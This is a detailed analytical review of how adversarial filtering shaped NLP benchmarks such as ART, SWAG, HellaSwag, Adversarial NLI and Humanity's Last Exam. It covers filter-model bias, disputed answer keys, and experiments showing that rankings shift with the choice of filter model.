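tᵢ = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(0.3(i − 37.5)))

At *i* = 37.5 the exponent is zero and the temperature is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. The values on either side are:

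| Round | 0 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

For the first half of the run, the algorithm tries to replace almost every held-out pair that the filter gets right, but by the last round it tries to replace fewer than one in four of them.

Filtering can pair any two hypotheses from the pools, so the final distractor need not be an edited version of the final key. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives an example in which Alec works at a renaissance fair and, later, "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The key is that Alec's phone started ringing during a performance, and the distractor is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Changing four or five words would not turn one sentence into the other. Filtering therefore reduced some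 of the control over wording that the editing task had provided.

### A worked example

Suppose a story has two plausible hypotheses, *a* and *b*, and three implausible ones, *x*, *y* and *z*. The filter model scores the plausible ones 2.0 and 1.2, and the implausible ones 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The six possible pairs have these margins:

| | *x* (0.5) | *y* (1.0) | *z* (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (2.0) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
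| *b* (1.2) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

If the story starts with the pair (*a*, *x*), the filter gets it right by a margin of 1.5. Replacing only the distractor, as SWAG's algorithm does, could reduce the margin only to 0.5, and the filter would still be right. Replacing the key as well makes (*b*, *z*) available, with a margin of −0.3, so the filter gets the item wrong and it counts as hard.

A second model might score *b* at 1.9 and *z* at 0.4. Its margin on the new pair is 1.5, the same as the filter's margin on the old pair, so the item is easy for it. The filter may have scored *b* too low because of an unusual phrase, or *z* too high because its words often appear in similar stories. Another model may not make either mistake.

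The filter may also score *b* low because *b* is a poor explanation, and *z* high because the worker who edited it failed to make it implausible. In that case the scores are right and the key is doubtful. Filtering both keys and distractors makes this more likely than filtering distractors alone, because the algorithm selects weak keys as well as strong distractors.

### How the filter changed the gap between BERT and GPT

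Before any filtering, the fine-tuned BERT model that reads both observations together scored about 88%, and fine-tuned GPT scored about 80%. The table compares these scores with those after filtering.

| Test pairs | BERT (%) | GPT (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Filtered with GPT | 72.0 | 52.6 | 19.4 |
| Filtered with BERT | 68.6 | 63.1 | 5.5 |

The stories and the task are the same in all three rows. BERT looks far better than GPT at abductive reasoning on the GPT-filtered pairs, where GPT scores barely above chance, but the two models are fairly close on the BERT-filtered pairs. The filtered scores are averages of five training runs, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.9 points, so variation between runs cannot account for the change.

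Each model lost more when it was the filter. GPT lost 27.4 points under its own filter and 16.9 under BERT's, while BERT lost 19.4 under its own and 16.0 under GPT's. Both models therefore seem to lose 16 or 17 points whichever of them does the filtering, and the filter model loses an extra amount, about 3 points for BERT and more than 10 for GPT.

The drop in scores that both models share is the better evidence that filtering made ART harder in general. It could come from the removal of cues that both models had used, but also from harder inferences, disputed answer keys, or mistakes common to two Transformers from 2018. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

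Bhagavatula and colleagues checked for simple artifacts with two weak classifiers. One used features such as length, word overlap and sentiment, and scored 50.6%. The other averaged word representations and scored 50.5%, so these crude cues barely help on the filtered test. BERT scored 59.5% when given only the hypotheses, without either observation. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since certain events are more common than others whatever the story, but subtler cues may also contribute.

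### What happened to the signal of joint reasoning

ART is supposed to require both observations at once. To test this, Bhagavatula and colleagues compared a "fully connected" BERT model, which reads both observations and the hypothesis together, with a "linear chain" model, which considers each observation separately. Bayes' rule shows the difference. The probability that a solver should maximise is:

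P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

The linear chain replaces the first factor with P(O₂ | h), which leaves out the first observation, O₁. In practice, it sums two scores, one for how well the hypothesis fits O₁ and one for how well it fits O₂.

The story of Carl and the flour tortillas shows how the linear chain can choose the wrong answer. Suppose that a rude cashier and a lack of flour tortillas each have a 5% probability given that Carl went to the store, and that an ordinary shopper leaves very frustrated 60% of the time after meeting a rude cashier but 10% of the time after finding only corn tortillas. The linear chain scores the cashier at 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and the tortillas at 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so it wrongly picks the cashier. The fully connected model can take into account that Carl came desperate for flour tortillas. If that raises his chance of frustration from 10% to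 90%, the tortillas score 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is higher than the cashier's 0.03.

These are the BERT results, in per cent:

| What BERT sees | Filtered with GPT | Filtered with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses only | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| First observation and hypotheses | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| Second observation and hypotheses | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| Both observations, separately (linear chain) | 65.3 | 68.9 |
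| Both observations, together (fully connected) | 72.0 | 68.6 |

Joint reading added 6.7 points under the GPT filter but nothing under the BERT filter. In this table, the well-known figure of 68.9% for the best BERT model on ART belongs to the linear chain, although the paper's text credits it to the fully connected model. BERT scored 66.6% without seeing how the story began, about two points less than with the full input.

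ART's results don't show that joint reasoning is no help with its stories, because the fully connected BERT was also the filter. The algorithm tended to replace pairs that this model got right by reading the observations together, and to keep pairs where doing so misled it. Bhagavatula and colleagues had chosen this model because it performed best on the GPT-filtered pairs, so their procedure selected against the ability they most wanted to measure, at least in the form BERT had it.

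Some of the advantage may have survived. For 1,000 random test items, crowd workers judged whether the distractor was wrong because it didn't follow from the first observation, didn't lead to the second, or made a story that was coherent but less plausible than the correct answer.

| Problem with the distractor | Share of items (%) | Fully connected (%) | Linear chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely after the first observation | 32.5 | 73.6 | 71.6 |
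| Unlikely before the second observation | 45.3 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Coherent but less plausible | 22.2 | 62.5 | 58.5 |

The fully connected model leads by four points on the coherent distractors, where weighing the whole story should matter most. But that group has only 222 items, so the lead is about nine items. The linear chain leads by about seven items in the middle row. A real effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

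### Whether ART stayed hard for new models

Bhagavatula and colleagues wrote that filtering "disproportionately impacts the model used as the adversary", but noted that it also made the test harder for the other model. They took this as "a reasonable indicator, albeit not a guarantee" that ART would remain challenging for future models.

Within a year, new models had closed most of the gap to human performance. *L2R2* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2020) lists scores from ART's public leaderboard of 66.75% for BERT-Large, 83.91% for RoBERTa-Large and 92.90% for people. RoBERTa scored this high even though it is closely related to the filter model.

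RoBERTa may simply have been much better at this kind of reasoning. One way to check is to see how far BERT trails it on tests that BERT was not used to filter. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested the same models on ART's development set and on parts of SNLI and MultiNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. The scores below, in per cent, use the original answer keys. XLNet is another large language model from 2019.

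| Model | ART | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 68.0 | 72.7 | 61.2 |
| XLNet-Large | 81.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 85.3 | 74.9 | 67.4 |

BERT scores 17 points below RoBERTa on ART, but only two points below it on the SNLI items and six on the MultiNLI items, which fits the idea that ART is unusually hard for BERT. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Nie and colleagues had picked SNLI and MultiNLI items on which the original annotators were split three to two. Such disagreement lowers every model's score and narrows the gaps between them. A better test would compare how far BERT's and RoBERTa's scores each fall when the same ART stories go from unfiltered to filtered pairs.

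Zhu and colleagues argued that a hypothesis is rarely just true or false, since any could have happened and they differ only in probability. So they trained models to rank all the hypotheses for a story, about 13 on average, instead of choosing between two. Ranking raised BERT-Large from 67.75% to 73.30% on the development set, and RoBERTa-Large from 85.64% to 88.45%. They attributed BERT's larger gain to its use as the filter, and concluded that ranking makes a model more robust to adversarial items.

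That inference is doubtful because BERT also had more errors to correct, and ranking removed about 17% of them, compared with about 20% of RoBERTa's. Still, the same BERT model gained more than five points when trained differently on the same hypotheses, so its original score was not the limit of what it could infer.

### How reliable the keys are

The 91.4% human accuracy on ART comes from majority votes. The paper's main text mentions three voters per item, while its appendix mentions seven, who could also answer "None of the above". Voting cancels out many individual slips, so the figure is a poor guide to how well one person would do. In Arthur's study, 120 people answered items from ART's test set on their own, with instructions to be as fast as they could while staying accurate, and averaged 78.8%.

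Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of the 1,532 items in the development set. They screened their workers with items that had clear answers, and kept testing them as they worked. On 10.64% of the items, or about 163, most workers preferred the hypothesis that ART counts as wrong.

In one of these items, Sadie was on a huge hike and luckily pushed herself to reach the peak. The answer marked correct is that she wanted to go to the top, but 58 of the 100 people preferred the other hypothesis, that she almost gave up midway, which arguably explains better why she had to push herself. In another, Uncle Jock comes into money, lives well for a year and is poor again. The answer marked correct is that he went to town and spent on extravagant things, but 52 people preferred the hypothesis that he managed his finances poorly, and both could easily be true.

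People nearly all agreed on many items in the dataset, but were close to evenly split on another sizeable group. Models did very well where people agreed, but most models scored below 60% on the items with the least agreement. Nie and colleagues question whether it is worth trying to improve scores on those items.

All the items they relabelled had been filtered, so their data cannot show whether filtering increased the share of doubtful keys, although the worked example above gives a reason to expect it.

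Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) make a different criticism of the answer keys in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?*. They argue that many depend on enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise. In the story about Jenny, the thief explains the mess only if "the house" he broke into is Jenny's. In another item, Ron starts a job as a landscaper and is immediately fired for insubordination. The options are that Ron ignored his boss's orders and called him an idiot, or that the boss called Ron an idiot. People may bring different assumptions to such stories and so disagree about the answer.

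Neither example is very damaging. Any reader will assume that the house is Jenny's, and insulting the boss is clearly a better explanation for a charge of insubordination than being insulted by him. Everyday explanation always depends on such background assumptions, so a test without them would not measure it. Nguyen and colleagues' objection to the forced choice is more persuasive. Every ART item has one right and one wrong answer, even when both hypotheses are plausible or neither is. The stories of Sadie and Jock show that this is a problem in practice.

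### Scores since 2024, and what researchers make of them

Scores on ART have risen only slightly since 2020:

| Year of study | Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 68.9 | Bhagavatula and colleagues |
| 2020 | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned with ranking | 86.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3 32B, prompted | 78.2 | Salimi and colleagues |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 82.0 | Salimi and colleagues |
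| 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 85.2 | Salimi and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4, prompted | 87.2 | Salimi and colleagues |
| 2026 | Kimi-K2-Thinking, 160 items | 88.1 | Arthur |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-R1, 160 items | 89.4 | Arthur |

Scores on ART were already levelling off in 2024. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored about 85%, and the version with 405 billion did hardly any better. On the other four inference benchmarks they tested, the largest model was clearly ahead. Much of ART overlaps with public text, probably because its stories come from a public collection, so the models might have seen the items before. But in two models that they trained themselves, the overlap did not raise the scores.

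Disputed answer keys could explain the plateau. Someone who always gave the answer that most people prefer would score only 89.4% on the development set, and the best models are already close to that. To score much higher, a model would have to agree with ART's keys where most people do not, which would be weak evidence of better reasoning.

Salimi and colleagues also had models write their own explanations for ART's stories. A language model compared these with the human-written ones and preferred GPT-5.4's explanation 71.3% of the time. An inability to explain everyday events is therefore probably not why GPT-5.4 misses 13% of the multiple-choice items, though this evidence should be treated with caution because the judge was also a language model. Salimi and colleagues suggest that ART may be "relatively shallow" for the strongest models.

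Other recent work is less critical of the filtering or the original scores. The review *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) still cites the best model's 68.9% against humans' 91.4% when describing how well language models reason abductively, although it warns that the test set may have leaked. Arthur writes that the filter kept hypotheses that are harder to tell apart, and that this "demands deeper reasoning from participants and models".

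Arthur's data allow a partial test of this claim. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. But 47.8% is slightly below chance, which we would also expect if many of these items had disputed keys. DeepSeek-R1 missed 17 of the 160 items, or 10.6%. This is almost the same as the share of keys that Nie and colleagues found most people reject, though they studied a different set of items.

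Disputed keys probably don't fully explain why some items are hard. Arthur also ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at two levels of reasoning effort. On the one-third of items that people found hardest, it scored 53.8% with low effort and 69.2% with high effort. If these items were hard only because their keys were arbitrary, extra reasoning should not have helped so much, so careful thought must help on at least some of them. Arthur tested no unfiltered pairs for comparison, so these results don't show whether the filter is responsible.

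The best evidence that ART still measures something about abduction is in *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026). *CEDAR-GRPO* trained four small open models on other abductive tasks, such as finding a missing fact or judging a cause. The training rewarded correct answers, attention to the evidence, and reasoning from the evidence towards an explanation. All four models improved on a test of 400 ART items. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from 73.5% to 80.0%.

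For two of the models, the team ran a control that rewarded only correct answers and varied the training material. Qwen3-4B rose from 65.25% to 71.75% after training on abductive tasks, but scored 64.5% after training on general reasoning tasks. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 70.25% to 73.5% with abductive tasks and slipped to 69.25% with general ones. With 400 items, differences of three points could be chance, but abductive training did better for both models. ART scores therefore seem to depend partly on a skill that other abductive tasks train and general reasoning tasks don't.

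## Why a filtered test can be hard for one model family without testing reasoning

BERT and GPT each lost the most accuracy on ART when a model of their own kind did the filtering. This can happen on any filtered benchmark, because the filter keeps items that one particular model gets wrong, and that model's errors may have little to do with reasoning.

### What a low margin consists of

An item's margin can be low for three reasons:

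- The item is difficult, so other models, and perhaps people, struggle with it too.
- The filter model has a quirk that other models may not share, such as underrating an unusual phrase.
- The key is wrong or disputed, so the filter model loses marks for a sensible answer.

For item *i*, the margin can be written as a sum:

mᵢ = c − Dᵢ − Qᵢ − Kᵢ

Here c is the margin on an easy item with a sound key, and Dᵢ, Qᵢ and Kᵢ are the amounts by which difficulty, quirks and a faulty key reduce it. If c is 3, an item has a margin of −1 when one of Dᵢ, Qᵢ and Kᵢ is 4 and the other two are 0. The filter keeps all three kinds of item, and the margin cannot be used to tell them apart. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four benchmarks with 18 models. They could not tell whether the surviving items were genuinely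 difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The filter keeps an item when D + Q + K is greater than c. If the three parts vary independently, an item with a larger D is more likely to pass, so the kept items have more real difficulty on average than the original pool. The same is true of Q and K, so filtering also raises the average contribution from quirks and faulty keys.

Filtering most increases the part that varies most between items. If all three parts follow normal distributions, an item's excess over the average total divides between them in proportion to their variances. Suppose difficulty (D) and quirk (Q) each have a variance of 4, and key fault (K) has a variance of 1. An item whose total is 3 points above average has, on average, 1.33 points of extra difficulty, 1.33 of quirk and 0.33 of key fault. For a second model with unrelated quirks, the same item's total is, on average, only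 1.67 points above average.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme measurement, a second measurement is usually less extreme, because some of the causes of the first don't recur. Real faults in answer keys don't follow a normal distribution, since most keys are fine and a few are plainly wrong, but this changes only the size of the effect.

Quirks can also raise a margin. If the filter model can use an annotation artifact that points to the key, Q is negative and the filter tends to discard the item, as it was designed to do.

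### An invented example with 1,000 items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 are hard, 50 are mislabelled and 850 are ordinary. Every model gets 50% of the hard items right, 20% of the mislabelled ones and 90% of the ordinary ones, so every model scores 82.5%. The builder then keeps only the 175 items that model A misses.

| Kind of item | Before filtering | Kept | Share before (%) | Share after (%) |
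|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 10 | 29 |
| Mislabelled | 50 | 40 | 5 | 23 |
| Ordinary | 850 | 85 | 85 | 49 |

Nearly half of the new test consists of ordinary items that A happened to miss. Model B is as good as A, but its errors are independent of A's. It gets 25 of the hard items, 8 of the mislabelled ones and 76.5 of the ordinary ones, for a score of 109.5 out of 175, or about 63%. Model C is from the same family as A and shares half of A's errors on ordinary items, so it gets only 42.5 of the ordinary items and scores about 43%. B and C had the same score on the full benchmark, but they are about 20 points apart on the new test.

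Correcting the keys would not close this gap. If the builder deleted the 40 mislabelled items, B would score 75% and C 50%. The mislabelled items also lower the highest score that good reasoning can reach. A solver who always chose the correct answer would score 95% on the original benchmark but only 77% on the filtered one.

In practice, B would not be completely independent of A. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different developers. If B also got a quarter of A's ordinary errors wrong, instead of a tenth, its score on the filtered test would fall from 63% to 55%.

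Agreement on wrong options is only indirect evidence that models share quirks, because errors in the answer key would also lead good models to agree on the correct answer when it is marked wrong. Still, the finding suggests that filtering with a strong model may lower the scores of all strong models, including those from other developers. The benchmark would then look hard for all of them, even if much of the difficulty came from mistakes that current models share.

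### Wrong keys in a filtered exam

In the example, the share of mislabelled items grows more than fourfold and the share of hard items less than threefold, because models very reliably fail items with a wrong answer key.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 expert-written questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these passed, they would have made up about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers, who would have had to catch them.

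The reviewers seem to have missed many errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the exam with experts and models. It approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. Questions this specialised would probably contain many errors even without filtering, and nobody has audited the questions that the models answered correctly, so the filter's contribution to the errors is unknown.

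### Retesting the filter model and retraining it

In the invented example, model A scores zero on the filtered test because the test contains only the items A got wrong. The zero is almost useless as a measure of A's ability, since A got 82.5% of the original items right. If a developer retrains A, the new copy will repeat some of the old mistakes and avoid others.

*Beat the AI* (2020) measured the difference on reading-comprehension questions. People wrote the questions, and the builders kept only those that a given model (BERT, RoBERTa or the older BiDAF) answered wrongly. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that exactly matched the correct one on questions selected against it.

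| Model | The same copy | A new copy, same training data | A new copy, also trained on questions selected against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 34.7 |

The new copies in the middle column differ from the originals only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, so the 12 to 19 points they recover reflect chance differences between training runs. Extra training on 10,000 questions selected in the same way helped BERT and RoBERTa much more, but that gain could come from better reasoning or from learning the habits of people who write questions to fool a model.

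Some weaknesses remained after retraining. After training on all the training sets combined, RoBERTa beat BERT by 2.1 points on the questions selected against BiDAF and by 3.0 points on those selected against BERT, but trailed BERT by 1.4 points on those selected against RoBERTa. These gaps are small, but we would expect the reversal if each type of model has its own weaknesses.

Phang and colleagues found a clearer sign of this on Adversarial NLI. People wrote its second and third rounds to defeat RoBERTa, and when Phang and colleagues trained their own copy of RoBERTa-Large, it scored markedly below chance on both. If the items had merely been too hard, the model would have scored at about chance, so it must have favored particular wrong answers.

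On HellaSwag, by contrast, BERT-Large was the filter model and still scored highest after retraining, with 47.3% against 41.7% for GPT and 33.3% for the best ELMo model. Zellers and colleagues concluded that making the benchmark adversarial for BERT had made it adversarial for every other model too. Filtering did not eliminate BERT's lead, but without scores on the unfiltered endings, we can't tell whether it reduced that lead.

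A model tested on questions it helped filter is close to the case of the same copy in the table, and only randomness in its answers lifts its score above zero. Phan and colleagues explain the low but non-zero scores on Humanity's Last Exam this way. At release, those scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. They warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Cues that the filter model cannot use

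Filtering can also leave scores too high, because it doesn't tend to remove items containing an artifact that the filter model can't use. Suppose 40% of the items on a two-option test contain such an artifact. About 40% of the items that survive filtering will contain it as well. A later model that uses the artifact and guesses on everything else will score about 70% without any reasoning, which is more than the capable model B scored in the invented example.

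SWAG's filter missed cues that BERT could use. When Zellers and colleagues removed the context and scrambled the words in each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best ELMo model had scored on the intact questions. More recently, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 51.5% of the items on the legal exam in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* without seeing the question, although the filter model had scored only 20.4%.

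A stronger filter model removes more of the cues in the hypothesis that give away the label. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different models, then trained RoBERTa to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% before filtering to 53.6% after filtering with a pre-BERT model, 49.5% with BERT and 48.5% with RoBERTa. Even 48.5% is well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

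The filter model's mistakes can become a cue to the right answer. On a two-option test that contains only items the filter model gets wrong, anyone who always picks the option the filter model didn't choose will get a perfect score. Filters that retrain in rounds offer some protection against this.

### Adversarial benchmark contamination

In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) use the term "adversarial benchmark contamination" for the bias that arises when builders select or create harder items for a benchmark. They are especially concerned with items chosen because earlier systems failed them, since the test then depends on those systems. This differs from the more familiar kind of contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training data.

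They also show when a score can be corrected. A model's overall accuracy is the sum, over all difficulty levels *h*, of the share of items at that level times the model's accuracy on them:

R = Σₕ p(h) × R(h)

If the builder has only increased the share of difficult items, researchers can measure R(h) on the new test and combine it with the original shares. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained an image classifier on a set in which half the pictures were among the hardest available. It scored 69.1% on a test built the same way. The corrected estimate for ordinary pictures was 76.4%, and the classifier actually scored 76.7% on them.

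The method requires the items at each difficulty level to be typical of that level. When the team also balanced the types of picture among the hard items, one estimate was almost four points too high. Filtering on a single model's mistakes breaks the requirement more seriously, as the invented example shows. B gets 90% of the kept ordinary items right, the same as before filtering, so the correction restores its true score:

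0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 82.5%

C gets only 50% of the kept ordinary items right because the filter selected those its relative missed. C's corrected score is therefore 48.5%, which is 34 points too low. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem by defining difficulty as the average error of many models and sampling the hard items without reference to any one model's mistakes.

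### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They accept that filtering can remove items that are easy because of trivial artifacts. But any imperfect model would do badly on a test made up only of items it got wrong, so a low score doesn't show that the test measures the right ability.

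They also worry about incentives, because a new model can top a filtered benchmark by making fewer errors than the filter model or merely by making different ones. In the invented example, if an unrelated model gets only 80% of the ordinary items right and does as well as the others on the rest, it scores 74% on the full benchmark and 58% on the filtered one, where it is well ahead of C even though C is the better model.

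Their other objection is that a good test of reading should cover everything reading requires, including what current models already do well. If the filter model handles negation reliably, filtering may remove most of the items about negation, and a later model that handles it badly will lose few marks. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) describes this loss of easier but necessary test cases as a major concern about collecting data adversarially.

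Bowman and Dahl would rather improve how people write and check items, and make unfiltered tests harder or larger. But the number of items needed grows quickly as accuracy approaches 100%. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. This is a good practical reason to find some way to concentrate on difficult items, provided their answer keys are reliable.

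### The case for letting models find the cues

Le Bras and colleagues had already given the main counterargument, which is that researchers who remove artifacts by hand can remove only those they recognise, while powerful models exploit patterns that people wouldn't think to look for. A method that uses a model to find these patterns doesn't need a list of them in advance.

In support, they compared how much accuracy different classifiers lost when SNLI was filtered with RoBERTa. A classifier that used only associations between words and labels lost 12.6 points, RoBERTa given only the hypothesis lost 23.5, and RoBERTa given both sentences lost 30.0. They suggest that filtering removed a wider range of artifacts than the two restricted classifiers could detect. That may be true, but the larger loss could also come from discarding legitimately easy items and keeping disputed ones. Human accuracy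 also dropped, and it dropped more with stronger filter models, which is consistent with this second explanation.

They also disagree with Bowman and Dahl about variety, arguing that large datasets contain too many repetitive, typical cases and that filtering preserves the unusual ones. When they filtered ImageNet, the remaining pictures of monarch butterflies were less alike than the deleted ones and included a cocoon. But a set can become more varied and still lose coverage, for instance if it keeps the cocoon and drops most of the ordinary butterflies.

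The disagreement is about why the filter model finds an item easy. SWAG's filter used only stylistic features, so any item it found easy almost certainly contained a cue. A current language model that reads the whole question may find an item easy because it has the skill the item is meant to test. Bowman and Dahl's objection therefore becomes stronger as filter models improve. It applies less to filters like those of *ExAct* and *SUREON*, whose models answer without the video, although background knowledge may still help them.

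### What each side predicts

Both sides expect filtering to lower every model's score, so a general drop can't settle the argument. In the invented example, B lost 20 points although there were no cues to remove. The two accounts make different predictions about other measurements:

| Measurement | If filtering mainly removes cues | If it mainly selects quirks and faulty keys |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the filter model's relatives | About the same as for other models | Larger than for other models |
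| Ranking of models under different filters | Mostly stable | Changes with the filter model |
| Human agreement on the keys | Stays high | Falls as filter models get stronger |
| Gains on other tests of the same ability | Similar to gains on the filtered test | Much smaller |

The defenders' account also implies that later models should score near chance when they see only the answer options. If filtering removes only the cues that the model used for filtering can detect, some later models should score well above chance.

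The first row of the table is especially informative because there is no reason to expect real difficulty to affect a model family most whenever that family supplies the filter. To test for this pattern, researchers must filter the same items with several models and then evaluate each model on every version.

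## Experiments on how the choice of filter model changes scores and rankings

In the largest experiment of this kind, Phang and colleagues filtered the same test items with each of 18 models in turn, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. The paper introducing ART had done this with two models. In the 18-model experiment, stronger filter models lowered nearly every model's scores, but the ranking changed with the filter, and most models ranked lower on items that their own pretrained base had selected. Studies of other benchmarks have found weaker effects, although most of them could have missed a moderate one.

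### Filtering four benchmarks with 18 models

The 18 models were all Transformers, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and the later models ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Their accuracy on the full set of MultiNLI test items ranged from 60.2% for MiniBERTa, a very small model, to 90.8% for the large version of DeBERTa-v3. Phang and colleagues also used SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They chose datasets that had not already been filtered against a model.

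AFLite normally removes easy items from a whole dataset before it is split into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues adapted it to change only the test items. In each round, 64 simple classifiers learn from the training items alone and then predict the answers to the test items too. A test item is removed if at least 48 of the 64 get it right. There is no limit on how many test items a round can remove, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of them.

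The team trained each filter model on only a small part of the training data, 10% for SNLI and MultiNLI and 5,000 examples for the other two datasets. For testing, they fine-tuned fresh copies on the full training set. A BERT model tested on BERT-filtered items therefore had the same pretrained base as the copy whose mistakes had determined the selection, but was fine-tuned separately. The team also repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering with three random seeds each and averaged the results.

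### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. When DeBERTa-v3-Large was the filter model, none scored above 45% on the items that remained, where chance is about 33%. Results on SNLI were similar. Scores dropped less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, and most models stayed far above chance even under the strongest filters. Phang and colleagues suggest that these two tests were still difficult for the models of the time, so the simple classifiers could not identify the easy items as reliably.

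The weakest models, the MiniBERTas and BERT-Base, were a partial exception. On three of the four datasets, they did slightly better as the filter model became stronger. One explanation is that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, so a weak filter model keeps the items that break those rules, and other weak models score below chance on them. A strong filter model gets such items right and removes them. If so, a filtered test is hard for weak models partly because a weak model was used to select its items.

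The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter, even when cases where a model was tested on items selected by its own base model were excluded. The ranking changed most on SNLI and MultiNLI under strong filters. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to score higher, though not in a consistent order.

Phang and colleagues give two possible interpretations of this. Filtered items may be unreliable for comparing models, or strong filters may leave items so hard that every model is close to guessing, so we should expect noisy rankings. On SNLI and MultiNLI, all 18 models ended up between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

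A rough calculation supports the second reading. Suppose 1,000 items survive and two models each have a true accuracy of 40%. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. Eighteen models spread over 10 points are on average only 0.6 points apart, so chance alone would reorder many neighbouring models. Averaging over random seeds doesn't remove this noise, because the number of surviving items stays small. Under either reading, small differences on a heavily filtered test are a poor basis for choosing between models.

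### The penalty for sharing a base with the filter model

The other main result is harder to explain by noise. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the items filtered using its own base model. Almost every model ranked lower on the filtered items, typically by several places, and none ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

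Random reshuffling would produce some of these falls, since a model at the top of a ranking can only go down. But it would also lift some models in the lower half, and that did not happen. The raw scores also suggest that the falls were not random, because on average filtering lowered the score of the filter model's own base more than it lowered the scores of the others.

The size of the penalty is harder to judge, because a small difference in score can move a model several places in the ranking. On the full MultiNLI set, the top seven models scored between 89.1% and 90.8%. If the best model lost two points more than the others, it would fall from first place to seventh. A drop of several places therefore shows that the filter penalized its own base model, but the penalty may be small.

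All 18 models were also fairly small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Phang and colleagues fine-tuned all of them. They did not test models like GPT-3, which people prompt without fine-tuning. The penalty could be larger or smaller for current models.

### Human agreement on the surviving items

SNLI and MultiNLI include five crowd workers' individual labels for each test item, so Phang and colleagues could check how much the workers disagreed about the items left after filtering. The table shows the average share of workers who agreed with the official label.

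| Filter model | Its accuracy on all MultiNLI items (%) | Agreement on surviving MultiNLI items (%) | Agreement on surviving SNLI items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| MiniBERTa (smallest) | 60.2 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 82.7 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| BERT-Large | 85.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 90.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Both datasets include only items on which at least three of the five workers agreed, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. Random labelling would produce about 65% agreement on the items that passed this rule. The strongest filter lowered agreement on MultiNLI to 73.2%, which is nearly two-thirds of the way from its normal level to the level expected from random labelling.

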